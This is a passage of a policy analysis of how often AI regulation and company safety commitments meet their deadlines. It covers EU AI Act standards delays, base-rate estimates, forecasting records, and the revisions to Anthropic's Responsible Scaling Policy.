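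The choice of experts matters because the draft standards involve more than engineering. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, lists the drafts' subjects as trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and a standard on bias must specify which differences in treatment a firm has to look for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that large technology companies dominated the work. It found that corporate interests accounted for 50% to 58% of the AI experts in the French, British and Dutch standards bodies, according to Euronews. The Commission replied with a survey of the European committee, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The two figures describe different groups, so both could be right.

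The group's complaint went to the EU's ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In November 2026 she found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), but she urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

The shortcut was meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026. By late October only the quality management standard was finished, and the small drafting group wasn't the reason. The responsible working group had unanimously agreed on that draft on 14 October 2025, the day the board's meeting began. So a large committee working by consensus can finish a standard, but quality management is mostly about company procedures, which are probably easier to agree on than a test for bias.

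The shortcut may still save time on the other standards, and part of it is becoming normal practice. Under CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, direct publication after a positive Enquiry becomes the default for European standards, and a Formal Vote is needed only if the text has had technical changes since the Enquiry.

### When a late document delays the duty

A late supporting document does not always delay the main deadline. When the code of practice for general-purpose AI models was late, companies asked for a grace period because they had little time to prepare. According to Euronews' *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, the Commission considered giving companies until the end of 2025 to implement the code. The legal duties still began on schedule.

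Developers of general-purpose models had a code to follow, though it had only just been finished, while firms with high-risk systems had no cited standard. The law also gave model developers a year before the Commission could fine them, so there was less need for a further grace period.

The US government's early AI directives had the same weakness as the high-risk duties, because agencies' plans depended on a White House memo that was late. China's labelling rules and California's frontier law avoided this problem because neither depended on an unfinished standard.

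The amount of work left when a deadline is set is a better guide to whether it will hold than the length of the timetable. The Chinese and Californian rules both took effect on time within six months of their adoption, while the European standards bodies had 23 months and missed their deadline.

Lack of staff affects even easy tasks. The major US agencies met the deadline for their AI compliance plans far more often than the others, several of which said they lacked money and staff. But tasks that need almost no new staff, such as naming a chief AI officer, tend to get done.

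### Lobbying, rivals and elections

Companies ask for more time before many deadlines, so a request alone is weak evidence that a deadline will slip. They asked for more time on both the EU's duties for general-purpose models and Colorado's new rules, and neither date has moved.

For the high-risk duties, the effect of lobbying is hard to separate from that of the late standards. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the postponement, but the missing standards gave legislators a good reason to postpone regardless of what the banks wanted. The late standards can't account for all of the slippage, though, because they don't explain why the EU also took some AI functions out of the high-risk category and let more firms use a simpler quality management system. Those changes don't prove that lobbying worked, since legislators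 may simply have thought the duties too heavy.

Competition seems to weaken voluntary pledges more than it weakens laws. A company may lose ground if it keeps a costly pledge and its rivals don't, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made some safeguards depend on what others do. A law puts the same duty on every rival in its market. Governments also worry about competition, and the UK's business secretary cited it as a reason for rejecting a frontier AI law. The EU and California still imposed duties on the same developers on schedule.

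A new government can end a promise quickly if the promise rests on an executive order, as President Biden's did. Laws are harder to undo. The duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act began on time even though the country elected a new president in June 2025, between the act's passage and its start date. A bill can also fail without a change of governing party, as the UK's frontier AI bill did.

Requiring consensus causes the most trouble when some participants oppose the result. Russia and the United States could block binding rules on autonomous weapons because the talks need every country's consent. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met on schedule, but attending a meeting commits a government to very little.

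### Who can enforce a deadline?

In the United States, someone harmed by a late rule can sometimes sue. Sylvester, in *Compelling Compliance*, explains that federal courts can order an agency to take action it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed." The Supreme Court has limited this power to specific actions that the law requires, such as issuing a rule by a given date. A judge can order the agency to write the rule but can't dictate its contents.

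Appeals courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a deadline set by Congress. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the cases against federal agencies, weighs the missed deadline alongside whether the delay threatens people's health and whether an order would take staff away from more urgent work. The Tenth Circuit orders the agency to act once it has missed the date. Sylvester prefers the stricter approach because Congress has already decided how urgent the work is. But an agency with 40 overdue rules can't put all of them first, which supports the D.C. Circuit's approach.

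Agencies meet court-set deadlines far more often than deadlines set by Congress, though people choose which delays to sue over. Some delays may go unchallenged because nobody can show the kind of personal harm a court requires.

Congress can also write a "hammer" provision, which automatically triggers a stated consequence if the agency is late. The EU's fixed start date for high-risk duties had a similar effect, because the duties would have begun whether or not the standards were ready. But the pressure fell on the companies that needed the standards, not on the committee writing them. Legislators also removed the threat by changing the date.

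The Commission can take a late member state to court, but it has much less power over CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations that write the standards. It told the Ombudsman that it can't interfere with the technical content of their work. The Commission could have written "common specifications" to replace the standards. It told the Ombudsman that it was worried about the delay but had no plans to write them, and that it might issue guidance instead. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* want the Commission to preside over the drafting of some digital standards. They are mainly concerned about industry influence, but the change would also give the Commission more control over the timetable.

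Even without a lawsuit, a deadline makes an agency more likely to act at all. In *From Legislation to Regulation*, Yackee and Yackee matched more than 40 years of US laws with the rules that several agencies issued in response. Agencies issued binding rules for only 41% of the authorisations to regulate. That figure includes cases in which Congress merely allowed a rule, but agencies often failed to act on clear orders too. They were more likely to issue a rule if Congress had required one or set a deadline.

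It is harder to tell whether deadlines also make agencies faster. Gersen and O'Connell noted in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that even basic statistics on how often Congress used deadlines were lacking. Simply comparing rules with and without deadlines can also mislead. Deadlines will look more effective than they are if Congress sets them mainly for urgent rules that agencies already want to write, and they could appear to cause delay if Congress sets them mainly for rules that agencies are resisting.

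### Is delay harmful?

Supporters of the EU's postponement argue that firms can't follow abstract rules well without standards. Smith expects other ways of showing compliance to be more complicated and more expensive. Two firms selling similar hiring software might also test it in ways that a regulator couldn't compare. The drafts of February 2025 also had serious gaps and would have made poor standards if CEN and CENELEC had published them on time. Bartoletti (2026), in *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance*, sees the extra time as a chance for companies to set up systems that will last.

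Opponents stress the effect on people in the meantime. In September 2025, 31 civil society organisations warned that late implementation by national governments would leave the Act's rights as "hollow promises", according to EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025). Someone rejected for a job by faulty software in early 2027 gains nothing from a better standard a year later. The exemption for systems already on the market makes some of the loss permanent.

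The EU was also criticized for how it made the change. Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act* objects that the Commission presented far-reaching amendments as technical ones and did not follow basic democratic procedures. Civil society groups had also been waiting for the Act's Advisory Forum, which is meant to give outsiders a voice. Applications closed in September 2025, and Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* complains about how long the Commission then took to set it up.

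Postponement can also encourage more postponement. A company that expects a deadline to move has less reason to prepare, and it can then truthfully say that it isn't ready. If legislators then move the deadline again, they reward the companies that waited, and competitors that spent money on complying early get nothing for it.

Much of the disagreement is about how useful the duties would be without standards. This probably varies by duty. An employer can stop using emotion-recognition software without a technical standard, and the ban on it started on time. A requirement for "appropriate" accuracy is much less useful if nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy. The EU could have postponed only the duties that most needed standards and started others, such as keeping records or registering systems, on the original date. That would have protected people sooner, but firms would have had to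 comply with the law in more stages.

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm the delay causes or how much it will improve compliance. The case for postponing also depends on whether the committee finishes the standards early enough for firms to use them before December 2027.

### What happens after a disaster

A shocking event can get a law passed quickly, but it does much less to speed up implementation. In July 2004 the commission on the 11 September attacks recommended national standards for identity documents, and Congress passed the REAL ID Act less than ten months later. Travelers were supposed to need compliant documents to board aircraft from May 2008, but Sylvester notes that the government repeatedly postponed this requirement, eventually to May 2025, 17 years late.

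The Dodd-Frank Act followed a similar course after the financial crisis, with a new law and then years of late rules.

There is less evidence on AI. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents within four months of gaining its enforcement powers. It already had a law, a staff and a list of companies to ask, so it could respond without waiting for anyone else.

### Signs visible before a deadline

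Observers can check for signs of some of these causes in advance. The ratings in the table are judgments based on how many cases fit and how easily something else could explain them. The signs often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. In the case of the EU's high-risk duties, for instance, standards were unfinished, companies were asking for more time and there was a formal proposal to change the law.

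A formal proposal by a government or legislature to reopen a rule is one of the more useful warning signs, but it may appear only months before the deadline. An unfinished document can be a much earlier warning. For example, the standards bodies reported significant delays in September 2024, nearly two years before the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Sign | What it suggests | Cases that fit | Cases that don't | Evidence |
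|---|---|---|---|---|
| The duty needs a document that isn't finished | Delay | EU high-risk duties, US agency plans under the 2019 order | EU duties on general-purpose models | Moderate |
| The technical work is finished, or firms can do it themselves, when the date is set | On time | China's labelling rules, California's SB 53 | xAI's own deadline for its framework | Moderate, few cases |
| Any participant can block the result | Delay or dilution | Autonomous weapons talks | UN Global Dialogue | Moderate |
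| A court can order action or impose fines | Late work is more likely to get done | US court-set deadlines, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Ireland, still late on NIS2 despite a court case | Fairly strong, but people choose which cases to bring |
| The promise rests on an executive order or company policy | Withdrawal or dilution later | Biden's AI order, companies' pledges to pause | US chief AI officers | Moderate, mostly from one change of president |
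| A government or legislature formally proposes to reopen the rule | Delay or dilution | EU high-risk duties, Colorado, New York's RAISE Act | Congress's failed attempt to block state AI laws | Moderate, because failed proposals get less attention |
| Companies ask for more time | Little by itself | EU high-risk duties | EU duties on general-purpose models | Weak |
| The start date is only months after adoption | Little by itself | New York's RAISE Act | China's labelling rules, California's SB 53 | Weak |

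## What base rate does the AI record support?

Governments, standards bodies and companies met 16 of the 44 dated AI promises with a known result on time (about 36%). Combining that record with the record for ordinary legal deadlines gives 38%, with a plausible range of 28% to 49%. But the average combines two groups with very different results, since legal duties started on time in 10 of 16 cases, while the standards, guidance and other work meant to support such duties arrived on time in none of eight.

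### The pooled record

The table covers promises whose first date had passed by early December 2026. "Within a year" includes promises kept on time. Each of the last six rows is a single promise that many agencies, states or companies had to carry out, so the numbers in those rows are counts of agencies, tasks, states or companies, not promises.

| Type of commitment | Due | Done by the date | Done within a year | Diluted | Withdrawn | Still open |
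|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start dates in laws and regulations | 16 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Standards, guidance and other supporting work | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Tasks in President Trump's AI orders since 2025 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Summits, UN talks and planned bills | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **All single promises** | **38** | **13** | **21** | **6** | **2** | **13** |
| US agencies' AI plans, 2019 order | 40 | 5 at most | Unknown | Unknown | 0 | 35 |
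| US tasks due within 180 days, 2023 order | 69 | 49 | 49 or more | Unknown | Order revoked in 2025 | None |
| US agencies naming an AI officer, 2024 | 35 | 24 or more | 33 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| US agencies' compliance plans, 2024 | 35 | 22 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| EU states naming AI Act authorities | 27 | 6 at most | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Companies' safety frameworks promised in Seoul | 16 | 9 at most | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

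"Still open" is the last known status, so some of these promises may have been kept since. Two of the eight pieces of supporting work, the EU's first AI standard and California's rules on automated decisions, arrived more than a year late, so they appear in none of the last columns. The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content counts as late because existing systems got four extra months. The 49 tasks from Biden's 2023 order are those Stanford could confirm about five weeks after the deadline.

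Three of the tasks in Trump's orders come from his December 2025 order against state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain how consumer-protection law applies to AI models. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of burdensome state laws and set rules linking broadband money to states' AI laws. All three tasks were due on 11 March 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the agencies had neither completed nor announced any of them. An FTC spokesman promised the statement "very soon". By 30 July it had reached the public comment stage, according to the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026).

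The same order gave the Federal Communications Commission a task due 90 days after Commerce identifies the state laws. The table omits this task because the 90 days had not started when Axios reported.

The table also omits periodic reviews. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementation Timeline* gives August 2025 as the deadline for the European Commission's first yearly review of the AI Act's bans. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published that review on 22 May 2026. Including it would add another late case.

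In the total of 44, each of the last six rows counts as one case and is scored by the share of its members that were on time. The compliance plans, for example, count as 0.63 of a promise kept. The six shares add up to 2.9, or about three. Adding the 13 single promises kept on time gives 16.

### Reference class forecasting

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making. The team expected to finish in about two years. One member, an expert on school courses, then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

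The members had based their forecast on their own plan and progress, although other teams' results were a better guide. Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a remedy in 1979. In the early 2000s Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned their idea into a practical method called reference class forecasting, and the UK's transport department published guidance based on it in 2004.

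To use the method, a forecaster picks a class of similar past cases, finds out how they turned out, and then adjusts for what is known about the new case. Someone estimating when the European standard on AI accuracy will arrive would start with how late other supporting documents have been, then adjust for how far the drafters have got.

The closest reference class for that standard has only eight cases, and most of the thousands of US rulemaking deadlines are about other subjects. A forecaster can use both through Bayesian updating.

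### Updating the 46% with AI cases

US agencies met 46.0% of the deadlines in Atherley's count of direct mandates from Congress. If we give this rate the weight of ten earlier observations, 4.6 were on time and 5.4 late. Statisticians write this as Beta(4.6, 5.4), a distribution that describes uncertainty about a rate. Its mean is the first number divided by the sum of both.

To update it, one adds the new successes to the first number and the new failures to the second. The AI record has 16 successes and 28 failures:

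- 4.6 + 16 = 20.6
- 5.4 + 28 = 33.4
- 20.6 ÷ (20.6 + 33.4) = 38%

The result, Beta(20.6, 33.4), gives a 90% probability that the underlying rate is between 28% and 49%. Without the AI cases, the range was 22% to 71%.

This estimate counts Atherley's 1,892 deadlines as only ten observations because none of them concerns AI, and even one agency's rate can swing widely within a few years. Giving all 1,892 full weight would assume that AI promises follow almost exactly the same rate as American rules in general, and the AI cases would leave the estimate at 46%. Counting the deadlines as 100 observations gives 43%, and ignoring them gives 36%, so the choice of weight moves the estimate by up to ten points.

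Atherley's 46% figure relies on the Unified Agenda, the government's catalogue of planned rules, but the legal scholars Nou and Stiglitz found that agencies leave many planned rules out of it. If the missing rules are the ones agencies least want to write, the figure is too high.

### How the answer changes with the counting

The table applies the same starting estimate to different ways of counting the AI record.

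| Way of counting | On time | Share | Updated estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each promise once | 16 of 44 | 36% | 38% | 28–49% |
| Each promise once, with dilution as failure | 15 of 44 | 34% | 36% | 26–47% |
| Each law, order or agreement once | 8 of 23 | 35% | 38% | 25–52% |
| Complete lists only | 9 of 21 | 43% | 44% | 30–59% |
| Every state, company, agency and task separately | 128 of 260 | 49% | 49% | 44–54% |
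| Start dates in laws only | 10 of 16 | 63% | 56% | 40–72% |
| Supporting work only | 0 of 8 | 0% | 26% | 11–44% |

Counting every state, company, agency and task as an independent case gives the highest overall estimate and a misleadingly narrow range. The 69 tasks in Biden's order make up more than a quarter of the 260 cases, but they shared a president, White House staff and political priority, so they mostly show how one administration performed. The 27 EU states move the estimate in the opposite direction, since at most six of them named their authorities on time.

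In their study of companies' White House commitments, Wang and colleagues gave 480 scores, which averaged 53.3%. The scores are not independent, because a company that does well on one indicator tends to do well on others. Judging by the spread between companies, the standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the average, is about 4.9 percentage points. It would be about 2.3 points if all 480 scores were independent. The scores therefore carry roughly as much information as 105 independent ones. They are not in the pooled record, because the companies' promises had no later deadline.

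Counting each promise once removes only part of the problem, because the 44 cases come from 23 laws, orders and agreements, and 14 of the cases come from the AI Act. Giving each of the 23 equal weight widens the range but hardly changes the estimate, which is some evidence that no single law is driving the average.

Treating diluted promises as failures lowers the estimate by only two points, because most of them already counted as failures for being late. The exceptions are the AI Act's staff literacy duty and some of the companies' safety frameworks. The effect would be larger for a planner who asks whether a promise was *ever* kept in full, since lateness alone would no longer count as failure.

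Postponed laws attract more coverage than punctual ones, so the cases least affected by selection bias come from complete lists, such as the AI Act's timetable or an audit that covered every large agency. In those cases, 9 of 21 promises were met on time (43%), compared with 7 of 23 (30%) among the rest. Selection bias would lower the on-time rate in the second group, as seen here, but it may explain only part of the gap because the two groups cover different kinds of promises.

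Even a good list can miss successes if it counts only tasks whose deadlines have passed, because it leaves out work finished early until that work comes due. Stanford's first audit of Biden's order covered 21 tasks that were due, but Stanford HAI also confirmed four others that agencies had finished early or that had no deadline.

The easiest way to improve this estimate would be to track more of the AI Act's supporting documents. The Future of Life Institute lists 39 pieces of secondary legislation under the Act, including nine guidelines, nine implementing acts, and eight templates or benchmarks. Some have clear deadlines, and others are left to the Commission's discretion. Recording what happened to all those with deadlines would give a much firmer rate than the present eight cases.

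### Promises that are still unfinished

Planners can calculate an on-time rate once the deadlines have passed, but an estimate of how late the remaining promises will be depends on when they are fulfilled. The Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958 and used in medical research to estimate how long patients survive, can include cases that are still unfinished. Each one counts as unfinished until the last date it was known to be so, and then leaves the calculation.

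The table lists six pieces of supporting work that missed their first deadline. Three are now finished, and for the other three the table uses the last date they were known to be unfinished.

| Months after the deadline | What happened | Cases still being followed | Estimated share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | EU code of practice arrived | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 5 | Last news of EU high-risk guidelines | 5 | 83% |
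| 11 | Last news of EU incident guidance | 4 | 83% |
| 14 | First EU standard arrived | 3 | 83% × 2/3 = 56% |
| 17 | Last news of the other EU standards | 2 | 56% |
| 38 | California's automated-decision rules arrived | 1 | 0% |

The unfinished share falls only when a commitment is delivered. The first EU standard was one of three cases still being followed when it came out after 14 months, so the share fell to two-thirds of its previous 83%. The high-risk guidelines and the incident guidance were no longer being counted by then, because the latest news on both is from late July 2026.

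By this estimate, 56% of late supporting work is still unfinished 14 months after its deadline. The figure would be 33% if we counted only the three finished cases, and 67% if we assumed that every case without news was still unfinished.

The end of the curve is almost useless. It drops to zero at 38 months only because California's rules were the last case left, and a single slower document would change it. Only the first year or so is useful, and that part rests on just six cases.

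The method also assumes that cases which drop out are no different from those that stay, which may be wrong for government rules. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* applied related methods to more than 11,000 US rules from 150 bureaus and found that agencies rush to finish rules when the political climate is favourable and hold them back when it isn't. An agency may be holding back a document that is unfinished today, in which case the document will take longer than the curve suggests.

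The curve doesn't cover withdrawn promises. Two of the 38 single promises (5%) have been withdrawn entirely, and that share could rise but not fall as the 13 open cases are settled.

The pooled table's "within a year" column may change too. So far 21 of the 38 single promises (55%) were done within a year of their first date. If Colorado's remaining duties and New York's RAISE Act both start on 1 January 2027, as planned, the share will rise to 61%.

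### How well have forecasters done?

Few people have made public, scoreable forecasts of AI regulation dates. These forecasts were reasonably accurate, but they mostly concern the adoption of the AI Act, which was the easier part to predict.

In December 2023, just after negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2023) asked whether it would be published before 25 May 2024. The 40 participants' final forecast was 16%. The EU published the Act on 12 July, so the forecasters were right to doubt the earlier date.

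On Metaculus, a similar site, Schoenegger (2021) asked when the Act would pass. The final community forecast was 30 May 2024, and the question resolved nine days earlier, on 21 May. By then the European Parliament had voted and only the Council's approval was left, so the small error is little evidence of how well anyone could have predicted the date in 2021.

Forecasters on the same site also correctly predicted the law's content. In *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023) asked about the models that the Act calls general-purpose. The forecasters gave a 99% chance that the Act would regulate these models, but a forecast about content doesn't help predict timing.

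In November 2025, a group of 85 forecasters gave a 35% chance that the European Commission would designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk by the end of the year (Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025)). One outcome can't show whether 35% was a good estimate. Judging that would take dozens of similar questions, and there aren't enough about AI rules.

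There seems to be no public forecast of the postponement of the EU's high-risk duties, the most important slip in the record. Officials' statements are the nearest substitute, and they were less accurate than the forecasting sites. Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that the Commission had promised to keep to the timetable before it missed its own deadline for guidance in February 2026. It had already proposed the postponement in November 2025.

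The European standards committee forecast more accurately after it gave up its original deadline. In September 2025 it projected its first standards for the second half of 2026, and the first one came in July. People doing the work may forecast well when they are free to give a realistic date, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

### Which rates are solid enough to use?

The best-supported finding is that supporting work from public bodies usually misses its first date. None of the eight pieces of supporting work was on time, and most of the EU states that had to name authorities also missed their deadline. A week before that deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule. Records outside AI show a similar pattern. US agencies met fewer than half of their direct mandates, and most EU states were late with the newest directives. The exact rate is much less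 certain. 26% is a reasonable estimate, but anything from about 10% to 45% would fit the evidence.

The table's estimate of 56% is probably too low for start dates written into law, because its prior is Atherley's 46%, which covers rule-writing, not start dates. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives 61%, with a range of 42% to 79%. Half of the 16 cases come from the AI Act, so this figure is usable only as a first guess. Only five cases are state laws, two of them on time, and one more law, whether on time or late, would move their rate by about ten points.

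The figures for how often US agencies carry out a president's orders come from thorough audits, but they changed greatly within a few years. Stanford RegLab reports that 12% of agencies published a plan under the 2019 order, while 86% of large agencies published compliance plans in 2024. Neither number is a stable base rate for the next order. The six tasks from Trump's orders are too few to show whether the current administration's rate is closer to 12% or 86%.

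Company pledges have the weakest basis. The Seoul frameworks are the only dated promise that many companies made together, so the 9 of 16 figure comes from a single deadline. Results also depend heavily on who signs. In Wang and colleagues' study, the seven companies that signed the White House commitments first averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. A forecast for a new pledge should start with the record of the companies that sign it, even if that leaves only two or three cases.

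## Which safety strategies depend on regulation arriving on time?

Late regulation most threatens strategies that need a government to restrain every major AI developer, such as approval before release or agreed limits on capability. A company can start publishing its risks or admitting outside testers without waiting for regulation, and liability law already exists. Anthropic's safety policy falls in between, because the company could carry out the early stages alone but hoped that governments would help with the later ones. In 2026 it dropped its promise to pause, partly because governments had not provided that help.

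### The 2023 design of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework.

Anthropic built its policy from if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because those levels were for models several generations away.

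The levels had force because Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing more capable models if the next safeguards weren't ready in time, and not to resume until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly promised that the company would neither train nor release potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

Anthropic allowed an exception, which it later widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

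Governments had a part in the plan from the start. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled expecting that some later safeguards, such as preventing misuse by a hostile state, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It had hoped that by then the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would be coordinating on these safeguards.

Anthropic never set a date for this help. It would be needed whenever the company's models reached the higher thresholds, so faster progress in AI would bring the deadline forward without speeding up legislation.

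### What changed in February 2026

Parts of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked. The company put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. But Anthropic rewrote the policy in Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, before it had to meet the harder safety levels.

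Anthropic's tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty weakened Anthropic's case for asking other companies and governments to act.

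The second reason was slow government action. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain much support in the US federal government.

Finally, one company might be unable to implement the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation that grades protection against theft of model weights. RAND considers its top grade, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

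| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards are inadequate, with an exception for rivals' conduct | Delay only in two stated situations | Withdrawal |
| Security against theft by states | Required for later models | Recommended for the whole industry | Dilution |
| Written case that risks from automated AI research are acceptable | Required once a model could replace a junior researcher | Recommended for the industry, at a higher threshold | Dilution |
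| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required | None |
| Report on overall risk | Not required in this form | Every three to six months | New duty |
| Goals for future safety work | Higher levels mostly undefined | Published list, not binding | New, but not a firm promise |

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither promise covers a close race with a rival whose safeguards are weak, which is where a law binding both companies would help most.

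### An honest correction or a broken promise?

Defenders of the change argue that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models.

Suppose three developers have a 1%, 2% and 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 4.9%. If the safest developer pauses and nothing else changes, that falls to 4.0%. But if its customers and money go to the other two, and their risks rise to 2.6% each, the total is 5.1%, slightly higher than before the pause. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The example also leaves out the chance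 that a pause would persuade others to act. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious.

The second defence is that the change was honest. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They argue that keeping the promise and then using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying the new reports and goals.

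Critics reply that Anthropic's staff had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that some people had chosen jobs because of it. They argue that a promise is not a commitment if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly accepts the first complaint. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". He adds that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had always included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

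That defence is stronger for the 2024 version than for the original, whose exception covered only an extreme emergency. Critics can also cite Anthropic's 2026 policy, which describes the earlier one as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

The timing gives some support to the charge that Anthropic dropped a commitment because it was about to become burdensome. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. However, Anthropic had already published a report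 on that model's sabotage risk, which covered some of the same material. It also kept every safeguard then in place, so the change spared it only future work.

### Revisions before and after version 3.0

Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and then extended the limit to six months. It said rushing had made the tests worse.

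| Version | Date | Main change for someone relying on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broader exception for rivals' conduct, longer gaps between full tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped, risk reports and public goals added |
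| 3.1 | April 2026 | Confirms that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust that helps oversee the company can demand an outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New definition of automated research, and redactions must be disclosed |

None of the four revisions after version 3.0 restored the commitment to pause. Version 3.1 only clarified that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy doesn't cover. In the July 2026 text, the company writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

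Under the new definition of automated research, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Version 3.4 clarifies that the second test is not met if other factors slow research as much as AI speeds it up. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. Anthropic determines whether that amounts to a doubling, so it still has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

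### How much other strategies need from governments

Anthropic has since proposed plans in all the main categories of AI regulation. This makes the plans easy to compare, although the fallbacks mostly show what one company is willing to do. The table lists the plans by how much they need from governments, from least to most.

| Strategy | Plan | Needed from governments | Assumed timing | If the rule is late |
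|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Anthropic: keep existing duties of care | Leave the law in place | Already in force | Victims can still sue under existing law |
| Transparency | Anthropic: publish risks, goals and research metrics | Extend reporting to every developer | Partly in force | Willing companies publish what they choose |
| Outside testing | Anthropic: evaluators working inside each company | Require rivals to take part | Now | Willing companies admit evaluators |
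| Approval before release | Anthropic: let the government block dangerous models | A new law, an agency and usable tests | Before severe risks that may come soon | Each company can hold back only its own models |
| Agreed limits | OpenAI: a series of capability limits. Anthropic: a legal speed limit | Permission to coordinate, enforcement, talks with China | OpenAI: before each step up in capability. Anthropic: within months | Individual companies slow down briefly |

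### Liability and transparency

Liability depends least on new legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not excuse them. Existing law already works roughly this way, so the risk is that a new law will weaken it.

Amodei doesn't think liability is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees, because companies' incentives still don't match the public's. Courts also act only after someone has suffered harm, and no company could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe. Liability can therefore give some protection while a safety law is delayed, but it protects least against the worst outcomes.

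Transparency can also begin without a new law. Anthropic's risk reports are voluntary, and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish some safety information.

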